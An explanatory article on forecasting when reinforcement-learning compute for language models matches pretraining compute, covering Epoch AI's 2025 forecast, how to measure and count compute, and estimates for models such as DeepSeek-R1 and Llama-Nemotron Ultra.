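# When reinforcement learning compute catches up with pretraining compute

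## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the 2025 forecast

Developers train large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of data. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

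Until late 2024, pretraining took nearly all of the computation. Then developers found that more RL made models much better at mathematics and programming, and they rapidly increased the computation they used for it. In May 2025 Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, pointed out that growth this fast would have to end soon. If RL kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs perhaps within a year, and could then grow only as fast as those runs do. Developers publish few of the inputs to this argument, so readers need to know what each number stands for to check it or redo it with later figures.

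### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a longer procedure than pretraining because the model has to write the material it trains on, while pretraining uses text that already exists. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes each part of the RL process and reports experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour).

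In their standard set-up, each step begins with 48 mathematics problems. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem, 768 in all. Each attempt can use up to 12,288 tokens for reasoning and another 2,048 for the solution, so a step can produce up to 11 million tokens. A grader then gives every attempt a score, called the reward. In mathematics, the grader can simply check the final answer.

The update depends on how each attempt compares with the other attempts at the same problem. Suppose four of the sixteen attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The software adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write what it wrote in the four right attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the other twelve. If all sixteen are right, or all sixteen wrong, every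 difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time. The new weights go back to the chips that write the attempts, and the cycle starts again. The longest run that Khatri and colleagues report took about 7,400 steps.

Generating the attempts and updating the weights both use compute, and the experimenters ran them on separate groups of chips. RL compute means the total for both in the run that produces the released model, excluding earlier trial runs and experiments.

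### FLOP and factors of ten

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Training takes so many that totals are written as powers of ten, where 1e26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 1e15 FLOP per second, so a single H100 at full speed would need about 3,200 years to perform 1e26 FLOP.

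Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts GPT-3, the largest model of the early 2020s when OpenAI released it in May 2020, at 3e23 FLOP, and GPT-4, from March 2023, at 2e25. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26. That is roughly 1,700 times the compute of GPT-3, or a little over three orders of magnitude more.

Over a range like that, ratios are more useful than differences. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a forecaster can plot two such quantities to find where the lines cross.

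Performance also seems to depend on proportional increases in compute. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, charts the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. Accuracy rises fairly smoothly along a logarithmic compute axis. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) likewise measures the gain "per decade of RL compute", meaning per tenfold increase. If this pattern holds, raising RL spending from $100,000 to $1 million improves performance about as much as raising it from $10 million to $100 million.

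The pattern has limits because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve fitted their results better than the power laws that researchers use for pretraining. The pass rate rises slowly at first, then steeply, then flattens towards a ceiling that depends on the training recipe.

### Why RL started small

Before 2024, developers already used a form of RL, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to shape a language model's abilities and character, but this step came after pretraining and used little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently received about 100 times more pretraining compute than post-training compute. Since post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, RL alone accounted for at most about one percent of these models' training compute.

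In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and RL trains it to make those steps useful. OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved an average of 12 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME math exams, while o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. The company also said that o1 kept improving as RL compute increased, which was a reason to use more compute in post-training.

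Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-5 illustrates the savings from new post-training techniques with a hypothetical model that used $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, the old ratio. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give the same overall performance on top of only $20 million of pretraining. The dollar amounts are invented, and the tenfold saving is a rough estimate that is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark. Even a much smaller saving would have given developers good reason to spend their next dollar on RL.

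They could also do so cheaply at first. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate of around $1 million for the RL phase of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose developer disclosed more than most. Leading laboratories at the time often spent tens of millions of dollars pretraining a single model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on the RL stage, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were already working to increase that spending to hundreds of millions and billions.

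### The forecast of May 2025

Josh You's forecast begins with the gap in compute between RL and the largest training runs, which had passed 1e26 FLOP. OpenAI had not disclosed the RL compute of o1 or its successor o3. He judged from the few reasoning models with public details, and from remarks like Amodei's, that the RL compute of both was probably still below that of the largest runs, though "probably not many orders of magnitude behind".

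The next premise is how fast RL compute grows. OpenAI had indicated that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, almost certainly meaning RL compute, and o3 came out four months after o1. From this one jump he inferred a growth rate of tenfold every three to five months, which compounds to a factor of roughly 250 to 10,000 over a year.

In his forecast, the largest training runs grow far more slowly, at about fourfold a year. This premise is much better supported than the other two. Epoch AI had compared hundreds of models released between 2010 and May 2024 and recommended a figure of four to five times a year. Its regularly updated *Trends in AI* page now gives five times a year for language models since 2020. The difference between four and five matters little compared with 250.

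Together, the premises imply that RL compute, which starts lower but grows faster, will reach the frontier of total training compute unless its growth slows first. The forecast was that this would happen "before long, perhaps within a year". A footnote adds that if the most RL-heavy models of the day were somewhere near DeepSeek-R1, and the pace held, convergence would probably come "by 2026". The two dates differ slightly, since a year from May 2025 ends in May 2026 and "by 2026" could mean by the start of that year. In September 2025, Epoch AI returned to the subject and wrote that the growth rates of the time probably could not last much more than a year, which put the end of the rapid growth nearer to late 2026.

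On this argument, once RL compute catches up with pretraining compute, its growth slows to the usual rate for training compute, about fourfold a year. When RL takes 1 percent of a run's compute, a tenfold increase in RL makes the whole run only 9 percent larger, which a developer can manage by reallocating existing chips. When RL takes half, the same increase makes the run 5.5 times as large. That is more than the largest runs usually grow in a year, and it depends on new chips and new data centres.

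Language models once used far less training compute than the largest AI systems, and their compute grew unusually fast until they caught up. Epoch AI found that the ten largest language models caught up around mid-2020, close to the launch of GPT-3, and that their growth then slowed to about fivefold a year. The date of the slowdown is uncertain (the 90 percent interval runs from April 2019 to December 2021), and the data are also consistent with growth of up to sevenfold a year afterwards. This precedent makes the 2025 forecast's pattern of fast growth followed by a slowdown at the frontier more believable, but it doesn't support the forecast's date.

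Josh You's central claim was conditional, and he named several things that could stop RL from scaling at all. Suitable problems might run short. Training on mathematics and code might not carry over to fuzzier work. Developers might need so many side experiments to find good tasks and scoring methods that research costs hold back the main run. He was also unsure what to count, because supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples serves some of the same purpose as RL, and he said that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company measured its training compute.

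These doubts affect different parts of the forecast. A shortage of tasks would have delayed the crossing without affecting the conditional claim, which covers only what happens if the tenfold pace continues. An error about where o1 and o3 stood would have changed the date even if the pace was exactly as he described. The claim that RL could not keep growing tenfold every few months for very long is the most secure, because it holds even if there are quite large errors in the rest of the forecast.

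### Growth in compute is not growth in performance

The tenfold and fourfold rates measure growth in compute, not how fast models improve. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reported them correctly. TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) also gave the fourfold figure as compute growth, but its headline presented a forecast about compute as one about innovation. Josh You had written only that progress "may slow down" once compute growth did, and had added that models might keep improving quickly, since better data or algorithms could have produced most of the gains so far.

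Performance can improve more slowly or more quickly than compute grows. Under the logarithmic pattern, multiplying compute by ten adds only a fixed amount to accuracy, but a new method can bring a large gain for little compute. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times as much pretraining compute to match its reasoning counterparts on three science and mathematics benchmarks, although the reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute. The estimate is very uncertain, and some of the gain comes from the longer thinking that reasoning models do when they answer. It is still enough to show that the pace of improvement can't be inferred from compute growth alone.

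### What a forecaster has to settle

Redoing the forecast requires first defining "catching up", since RL compute can equal the pretraining compute of the same model long before it equals the compute of the largest training run in the world. The next step is to estimate the current level of RL compute and its growth rate, both from limited disclosures. Together with the growth rate of the largest runs, these estimates give the date when RL compute catches up. Once that date has passed, as "within a year" of May 2025 now has, someone must check whether RL compute did catch up. The remaining question is how fast RL compute can keep growing when it already takes a large part of the budget.

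## Deciding what counts as catching up

Whether RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute depends on which pretraining run is used for comparison, what unit compute is measured in, which kinds of training count as RL, and whether failed runs and experiments are included. These choices can change the ratio of RL to pretraining compute by a factor of ten or more.

### The model's own pretraining or the largest runs

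A model reaches own-model parity when its developer has used as much compute for its RL as for its pretraining. Frontier convergence happens when RL compute reaches the scale of the largest training runs of the day, whoever runs them. Epoch AI's May 2025 forecast was about frontier convergence.

For a small model, the two points can be far apart. In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or less than about 6e25 FLOP. Suppose a developer splits 6e25 FLOP evenly between pretraining and RL. The model is at own-model parity, but the developer could still increase RL more than fifteenfold before the whole run matched the 5e26 FLOP that xAI used for Grok 4. Own-model parity therefore doesn't by itself end the period of rapid growth.

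A developer can also reach own-model parity by pretraining less. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI scaled up post-training for GPT-5 on a smaller model, partly because the necessary experiments take more time and compute on a larger one. Using a smaller model raises the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute even if RL compute stays the same.

Own-model parity is easier to check, because a developer can publish the ratio without revealing how much compute it used. Frontier convergence requires estimates of both RL compute and the compute used in the largest runs. It is still the better test of when growth must slow, because the number of chips a developer can put into one run limits growth.

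Matching pretraining compute is also different from matching total training compute. If RL uses as much compute as pretraining and the other stages are negligible, RL makes up half of the run. Because a run's total includes pretraining, RL compute can only equal the total of some other run. This factor of two matters little while RL compute grows tenfold every four months, since it then doubles in about five weeks. It matters more if RL compute grows fourfold a year, since doubling then takes six months.

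### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic capacity that a job uses, connects GPU-hours to FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which developers have duties under the EU's AI Act. Some of those duties depend on training compute, which the European Commission lets developers estimate with this formula:

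Training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Suppose a developer pretrains a model for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) on 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 1e15 FLOP per second. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its counting rules, gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical utilisation of large training runs. At 40 percent, the run uses about 3e26 FLOP. If the same chips then spend another 90 days on RL at 8 percent utilisation, they perform about 6e25 FLOP. RL has then matched pretraining in GPU-time with only a fifth of the FLOP.

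Utilisation is lower in RL mainly because the model writes its attempts one token at a time. In pretraining, a chip can process thousands of tokens of existing text together, and each weight fetched from memory serves all of them. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for every new token, along with stored results from the text so far. Its arithmetic units wait while the data arrives. Developers reduce the waste by generating many answers at once, so each fetched weight serves all of them, but the stored results for long answers soon fill the memory. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this movement of data between memory and processor as the main limit on generation speed.

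Chips also sit idle because some answers are much longer than others. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) trained two models to reason in Cantonese. The larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports a run in which waiting for the slowest worker wasted half of all GPU time on average. The chips that update the weights can wait too. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found that they were idle about 75 percent of the time for Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models.

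Published timings allow a rough estimate of the utilisation gap. *RollPacker* (2025) measured RL on a model with 14 billion weights and found that writing attempts took about 70 percent of each step and updating the weights about 22 percent. Under Epoch AI's counting rules, a training update needs about three times as much arithmetic per token as a forward pass, the calculation that produces a token, so updating accounts for about three quarters of the arithmetic in RL. If the chips had done all the arithmetic at the updating speed, they would have needed only about 29 percent of the step's time. Utilisation over the whole step was therefore about 3.4 times lower than during updating.

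Longer answers widen the gap. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that writing answers took 91 percent of RL time for a mathematics model with a 16,000-token limit, and more than 95 percent at limits of 32,000 or above. The same calculation for the 91 percent case gives a gap of about eightfold. Both estimates assume that every token written goes into an update and that updating is as efficient as pretraining. The two papers also propose ways to reduce this waste, and leading developers may already run more efficient systems than those measured. The fivefold gap in the example is plausible, but forecasters can't apply it to every run.

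*EngGPT2* (2026) reports one model's compute in both GPU-hours and FLOP. Post-training took about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours (1.6 percent) but 3.6e20 of 5.7e22 FLOP (0.6 percent), so its share was about 2.5 times larger in GPU-hours. The post-training figures include fine-tuning as well as RL.

FLOP are the right unit for comparing RL with the largest runs, because Epoch AI records those runs in FLOP. GPU-hours are the better guide to when growth must slow, because other jobs can't use a chip while it waits for data. If RL's utilisation were a fifth of pretraining's, RL would take half of the GPU-hours when it was only a sixth of the FLOP, so a developer would run short of chips sooner than a FLOP count suggests.

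Even FLOPs differ in how long they take to perform. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but Epoch AI and the European Commission count both kinds of operation equally. Nvidia used 8-bit numbers to generate attempts for its reasoning model Llama-Nemotron Ultra and 16-bit numbers to update the weights.

Dollar figures are often just GPU-hours multiplied by a price. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, gets $2.75 million by pricing each H100-hour at $2. A full dollar account could include costs that a GPU count misses. Most RL environments (the software in which a model attempts its tasks) run on servers without GPUs, as Patel and AJ (2025) point out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*. Dollar figures can also understate compute. Patel and AJ know of at least one laboratory that generates training data on chips that would otherwise be idle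 when customer demand is low, which uses real FLOP at close to zero extra cost.

Days of training are an even less useful measure because they don't reflect how many GPUs were used. After the first release of Olmo 3, its developers continued RL for 21 days, nearly half the 47 days that pretraining took. But the extra RL ran on 224 GPUs, while most of pretraining ran on 1,024, so the extra RL used about 12 percent as many GPU-days as the main pretraining phase.

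### Inferring utilisation from prices

Developers rarely publish the utilisation of their RL runs, so Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI compute online, tried to infer it for Grok 4 from xAI's prices. An xAI chart seemed to show as much RL as pretraining for the model. xAI charged $3 per million tokens the model reads and $15 per million it writes. Reading resembles pretraining, because all the tokens are available at once, and writing resembles generating RL attempts. Since the seller pays for chip time, Nesov suggested that the fivefold price difference might reflect a fivefold difference in utilisation. Equal GPU-time would then mean about 3e26 FLOP of pretraining and 6e25 of RL.

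This is weak evidence because prices also depend on demand and competition. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports measured speeds for a group of eight H100s, which read 52,300 tokens per second or wrote 22,300, a ratio of about 2.3. Using that ratio in Nesov's calculation would give about 1.3e26 FLOP of RL, twice his figure.

The ratio also depends on how quickly each user gets an answer. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports that one H100 handles about 74 tokens per second when each user receives 50 per second, but up to 1,376 in the best configuration tested. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports 1,779 and 15,868 for the same two measures on a newer chip. Speed may not explain the whole range, because other settings may also differ between the configurations. No customer is waiting during an RL run,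 so the developer can generate many more answers at once, and prices for a fast chat service could therefore overstate the utilisation gap. They could also understate it, because a chat service doesn't have to wait for the longest answer in a batch before starting the next batch.

### RL alone or all post-training

Counting supervised fine-tuning along with RL can change the result greatly. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for its released RL run and about 17,205 for supervised fine-tuning. RL alone is about 1.4 percent of the GPU-hours listed, and including supervised fine-tuning raises the share to about 34 percent.

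RL compute alone is the right numerator for testing the forecast, because the claim of tenfold growth was about RL, while all post-training compute is the right numerator for checking the older rule that pretraining took 100 times as much compute as post-training. Mixing the two would misstate how fast RL grew.

The same model also went through about 35,000 GPU-hours of continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an already pretrained model on more text. This counts as pretraining because the model is still learning to predict the next token. The original pretraining counts too, even if another company paid for it. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports 1,697 GPU-hours for its main RL stage and 327 for continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training together. RL took about five times as many GPU-hours as the other stages only because the comparison leaves out the pretraining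 of the models the project built on. Epoch AI's rules avoid this mistake by including the base model's compute in a model's total.

Scoring the attempts also uses compute. Scoring took almost no time in the first RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, but it took 5 to 13 percent of the time in each step in *RollPacker*'s tests, which included tasks judged by another language model. As more developers use models as judges, a count that covers only writing the attempts and updating the model will leave out more of the compute.

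### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model generated. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* divides the compute behind a distilled model into training the teacher, generating the outputs the student copies, and training the student. Most accounts include only the student's training.

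Epoch AI's totals leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which can be a large omission. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 percent as much compute as pretraining the model, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

Leaving out the RL compute used to train a teacher model can also make RL look less important than it was. Epoch AI estimated that RL used less than 1 percent as much compute as pretraining for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and less than 0.01 percent as much for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both models scored well on reasoning tests, but before RL they had learned from examples written by other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 for Llama-Nemotron Ultra and o3-mini for Phi-4-reasoning. Some of their ability therefore came from the RL used to train those other models.

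Rules differ on what to include. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, including text that is later discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps 10, all 100 count. The Commission leaves out the training of teacher models and of reward models, which score attempts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, proposes a narrower rule. It would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. This rule leaves out reusable synthetic data, although the study acknowledges that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

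The attempts in RL count under either approach, because the model writes them during its own training. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4e13 FLOP, and training on it took about 1e11. Counting only the weight updates would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute.

RL compute used to train teacher models is harder to count. Suppose a company uses 1e26 FLOP for RL on a large model, never releases it, and uses it to write training examples for five smaller models. If only released models count, the 1e26 FLOP are never counted. If each small model's total includes them, they are counted five times. The best solution is to count the teacher's RL once, as a separate run. It then counts towards frontier convergence, which measures how large RL runs have become, but not towards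 the own-model parity of the five students.

### The final run and everything around it

Epoch AI's training compute figures cover only the final training run. Erben and colleagues also recommend leaving out abandoned experiments, because their lessons add to general knowledge rather than directly to one model's weights. The European Commission likewise excludes failed experiments whose results the developer discards. A forecaster comparing new models with older ones should follow the same rule.

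For the cost of developing a model, this boundary leaves out most of the work, and it leaves out more of RL than of pretraining. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* gives these GPU-hours for Olmo 3:

| | Final runs | Final runs and development |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 4,074,452 |
| RL | 115,142 | 1,412,630 |
| RL as a share of pretraining | 9% | 35% |

Development made up about 92 percent of all the GPU-hours for RL, against 68.5 percent for pretraining. Including it therefore raises the ratio of RL to pretraining compute almost fourfold for the same models. These figures come from one research project, and the split at the largest companies may be different, but they show why a comparison needs to treat development the same way for RL and pretraining.

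In *CantoneseLLM v2*, counting failed runs raises the total for the main RL stage from 1,697 to 2,472 GPU-hours, an increase of 46 percent. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* says its figures exclude tests, discarded runs, retries and side experiments, which makes them easier to compare with other figures that cover only final runs.

The final run may also have no clear end. Patel and AJ note that a developer can release a model, continue its RL and then release an update, as the developers of Olmo 3 did. A model could therefore be below parity at launch and above it six months later, under almost the same name.

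### A checklist for parity claims

The forecast of May 2025 concerned the direct compute of RL, measured in FLOP against the largest training runs. These questions show whether a later claim is about the same thing:

- Does the claim compare RL with the model's own pretraining or with the largest runs of the day? If with its own pretraining, how large is the model?
- Does "parity" mean half of a run's total or as much as another entire run?
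- Is the figure in FLOP, GPU-hours, dollars or days? If it is in GPU-hours, what was the utilisation in each stage?
- Does the RL figure include supervised fine-tuning?
- Does the pretraining figure include the base model, even if another company trained it?
- Did another model write some of the training data, and does the total include that work?
- Do the figures for both stages cover final runs only, or failed runs and experiments as well?
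- Which version of the model do they describe?

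## Estimating how much compute RL runs use and how fast it grows

Outsiders can estimate how much compute an RL run used from the number of tokens the model generated, the hours its chips ran, or the money its developer spent. Josh You used all three in his May 2025 essay for Epoch AI. DeepSeek has since published enough about its model R1 to show that one of the estimates he relied on was far too high.

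### Counting tokens

RL compute is the product of six numbers:

RL compute = steps × problems per step × attempts per problem × tokens per attempt × active weights × FLOP per active weight per token

Active weights are the ones a model uses to process a given token. Some models use all their weights for every token, but DeepSeek-R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion.

To write a token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active weight, or 2 FLOP. Training on that token takes about 6 more: 2 to run it through the model again and 4 to calculate how each weight should change. RL therefore needs about 8 FLOP per active weight per token, compared with about 6 for pretraining, which uses existing text.

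Microsoft's small reasoning model is the easier of the essay's two examples to estimate. Its RL stage ran for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each problem. Josh You assumed 10,000 tokens per attempt, his by-eye estimate of a graph's midpoint, which gives about 460 million tokens in total. He used the pretraining figure of 6 FLOP per weight per token, so for a model with 14 billion weights, the total is about 4e19 FLOP. Using 8 instead of 6 would raise it to 5e19.

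The guess about length matters little, because RL would have used less than 2e20 FLOP even if every attempt had reached the maximum of 31,744 tokens given in Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025). The supervised fine-tuning before RL covered 16 billion tokens and used about 1.3e21 FLOP, roughly 30 times the RL estimate. That estimate is for a variant called Phi-4-reasoning-plus, since Phi-4-reasoning itself had no RL.

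DeepSeek-R1's RL compute took more guesswork to estimate. In Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Ege Erdil focused on R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that DeepSeek trained with RL directly on top of its pretrained model, V3. He took about 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt from graphs in DeepSeek's paper. The paper didn't give the number of problems per step or attempts per problem, so he used 1,024 and 64, the figures from DeepSeek's earlier work.

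Those numbers work out to 524 million attempts and about 2.1 trillion tokens. At 8 FLOP per token for each of the 37 billion active weights, RL took 6.2e23 FLOP, close to the 6.1e23 that Erdil published. Pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3e24 FLOP, so RL used a little under 20 percent as much compute as pretraining.

Erdil calculated the factor of 8 differently. V3's attention mechanism (the part of a model that draws on earlier text) uses an unusually large amount of compute, which at this length doubles the compute for writing from 2 FLOP to 4. He then added 4 for the update and left out the extra pass through the text. Including that pass would raise his estimate by a quarter. He considered the number of problems per step a much bigger source of uncertainty, and said that 512, which would halve the result, was quite plausible.

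### Converting GPU-hours

*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that Nvidia used about 140,000 H100-hours, on 576 chips, for the reasoning RL of Llama-Nemotron Ultra. At 1e15 FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 30 percent, that is about 1.5e23 FLOP. Nvidia built the model from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta pretrained with about 4e25 FLOP, so the RL amounted to about 0.4 percent of the original pretraining.

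The number of hours is reliable, but the utilisation is a guess. Josh You based it on large-scale training in general and noted that RL could be different. Utilisation could be lower, because Nvidia found that writing the attempts, the less efficient part of RL, took up most of each step. At 10 percent utilisation, the estimate falls to 5e22. The estimate could also be too low, because it uses the chip's 16-bit speed, while Nvidia used 8-bit numbers for writing the attempts.

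Nvidia also reports more than 90 percent "utilization of the GPUs", which probably describes how full the chips' memory was, or how much of the time the chips were busy. The phrase comes from a passage about fitting the model into memory, and 90 percent is far above the usual utilisation of large training runs. Using it in the formula would triple the estimate to 4.5e23, which is probably too high.

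The 140,000 hours also leave out two shorter RL runs that followed, one of fewer than 120 steps on following instructions and one of 30 steps on human preferences. These were probably small by comparison, but Nvidia doesn't report their hours.

### Converting money

The essay's evidence on spending comes from Amodei, who said in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL, that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working towards spending hundreds of millions. Josh You converted dollars to FLOP using DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining took about 3e24 FLOP and cost around $6 million at $2 per GPU-hour, or 5e17 FLOP per dollar. At that rate, $0.1 million buys 5e22 FLOP, $1 million buys 5e23, and hundreds of millions buy 1e26 or more.

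Amodei's remark gives an upper bound on the compute used in RL runs, but no lower bound. If he was right, no developer had yet spent hundreds of millions of dollars on an RL run, and the largest RL runs used well under 1e26 FLOP. He may, though, have had a particular model in mind or picked round numbers to make a point, and he knew Anthropic's spending directly but could only guess at OpenAI's.

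He was also writing about three months before OpenAI released o3, so the remark may not cover all of o3's training. Later in 2025, Patel and AJ similarly observed that labs generally spent little on RL, especially compared with pretraining, but they gave no dollar figure.

The conversion is also rough, because it assumes that RL uses chips as efficiently as pretraining. If RL ran at a fifth of V3's utilisation, $1 million would buy 1e23 FLOP instead of the 5e23 calculated from the pretraining rate.

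### Testing the R1 estimate

DeepSeek later revised its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and added the details Erdil had lacked. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version that appeared in *Nature* that September, refer readers to their supplementary information for the training cost. The figures for R1-Zero compare with Erdil's as follows:

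| | Erdil's estimate | DeepSeek's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Problems per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Attempts per problem | 64 | 16 |
| Attempts in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Chips | 2,048 | 512 |
| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |

The GPU-hours in Erdil's column come from his cost of about $1 million at $2 an hour.

V3's pretraining took about 2.66 million GPU-hours on the same kind of chip, so RL for R1-Zero used 3.8 percent as much compute as pretraining, compared with an earlier estimate of about 20 percent. DeepSeek spent another 41,000 GPU-hours training R1 itself and 5,000 creating fine-tuning data. The whole project took 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5 percent of pretraining, and cost $294,000.

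These are shares of GPU-hours, and the share of FLOP must be smaller if RL used the chips less efficiently. At the same utilisation as pretraining, 101,000 GPU-hours would give about 1.3e23 FLOP, around a fifth of Erdil's estimate of 6.1e23. His estimate isn't possible on his own assumptions, because each chip would have had to perform 1.7e15 FLOP per second for the entire run, and he put the chip's peak at 1.5e15.

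Counting tokens gives a much lower estimate. At Erdil's average of 4,000 tokens, 5.3 million attempts contain 21 billion tokens, a hundredth of his total. Generating and training on them would take about 6e21 FLOP, or 0.2 percent of pretraining. The attempts grew longer late in the run, but even an average of 8,000 tokens gives only 0.4 percent. If every attempt had reached its limit (32,768 tokens until step 8,200, and 65,536 after that), the same formula would give about 6e22 FLOP, still a tenth of Erdil's figure. The true upper limit is somewhat higher, because attention takes more compute per token in very long texts.

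The two calculations differ by a factor of 10 to 20, depending on the average length. They agree only if the chips ran at 1 or 2 percent of peak speed during RL, compared with the 23 percent that Erdil calculated for pretraining. This gap is wider than the three- to eightfold gaps that other measurements suggest, but DeepSeek's set-up makes it believable.

DeepSeek's software generated 8,192 attempts at a time and divided them among 16 steps, so the run consisted of 650 batches, each taking about 18 minutes. Erdil noted that DeepSeek served R1 to customers at around 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an attempt of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. If one attempt in each batch reached the token limit, waiting for the longest attempts would account for about 143 of the run's 198 hours, and most of the chips would have been nearly idle for much of that time.

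Erdil checked his estimate by calculating how long the run would take. At 50 tokens per second, 8,000 steps of 4,000 tokens would take 7 to 8 days, which seemed reasonable, and the run actually took just over 8 days. But a model can write many attempts in parallel, so the duration he calculated didn't depend on the number of attempts per step. He therefore couldn't tell from this check that he had assumed 128 times too many attempts.

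He also priced 2 trillion tokens at the rates DeepSeek charges customers and got between $600,000 and $2.2 million, close to his estimate of $1 million. But this check used the same token count, the number most likely to be wrong, so it repeated the mistake.

His dollar estimate was more accurate than his FLOP estimate. He put the cost of all of R1's training after V3 at $1 million, which he thought was as likely to be too high as too low. That is 3.4 times DeepSeek's figure of $294,000. He assumed far too much arithmetic, which raised the cost estimate, but also far too high a utilisation, which lowered it, so the errors partly cancelled.

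Josh You had argued that the RL training for o1 and o3 was probably not many orders of magnitude smaller than the largest training runs, because two models with public details, R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, appeared to have used more than 1e23 FLOP for RL. After the correction, R1 looks closer to 1e22, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra remains above 1e23 only if its utilisation was at least 20 percent. If o1 and o3 were similar to these models, RL started further behind than he thought and needed longer to catch up.

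### Why o1 and o3 remain unknown

Better figures for R1 still don't show how much RL compute OpenAI used for o1, because models with similar scores can use very different amounts. R1 and o1 performed about equally well, with o1 scoring higher on 6 of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported results for both. But if o1 had four times as many active weights as R1 and generated five times as many tokens during RL, it would have used 20 times as much compute.

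Prices are only weak evidence of model size. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, while DeepSeek charged $2.20 for R1. Josh You thought o1 was probably the larger model because it cost so much more to run. Erdil attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margins. Either company could also have been more efficient. DeepSeek had fewer chips and more reason to economise, but OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023.

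The Nvidia and Microsoft models are even less informative, because both had learned from other models' reasoning before RL began. *Llama-Nemotron* reports that fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions brought Nvidia's model close to R1's level, and that RL then took it past R1. OpenAI had no comparable model to learn from when it developed o1, so it probably had to use RL for much of what Nvidia and Microsoft got through fine-tuning. Microsoft used only 4e19 FLOP for RL, which shows how little a model may need after learning from a strong one.

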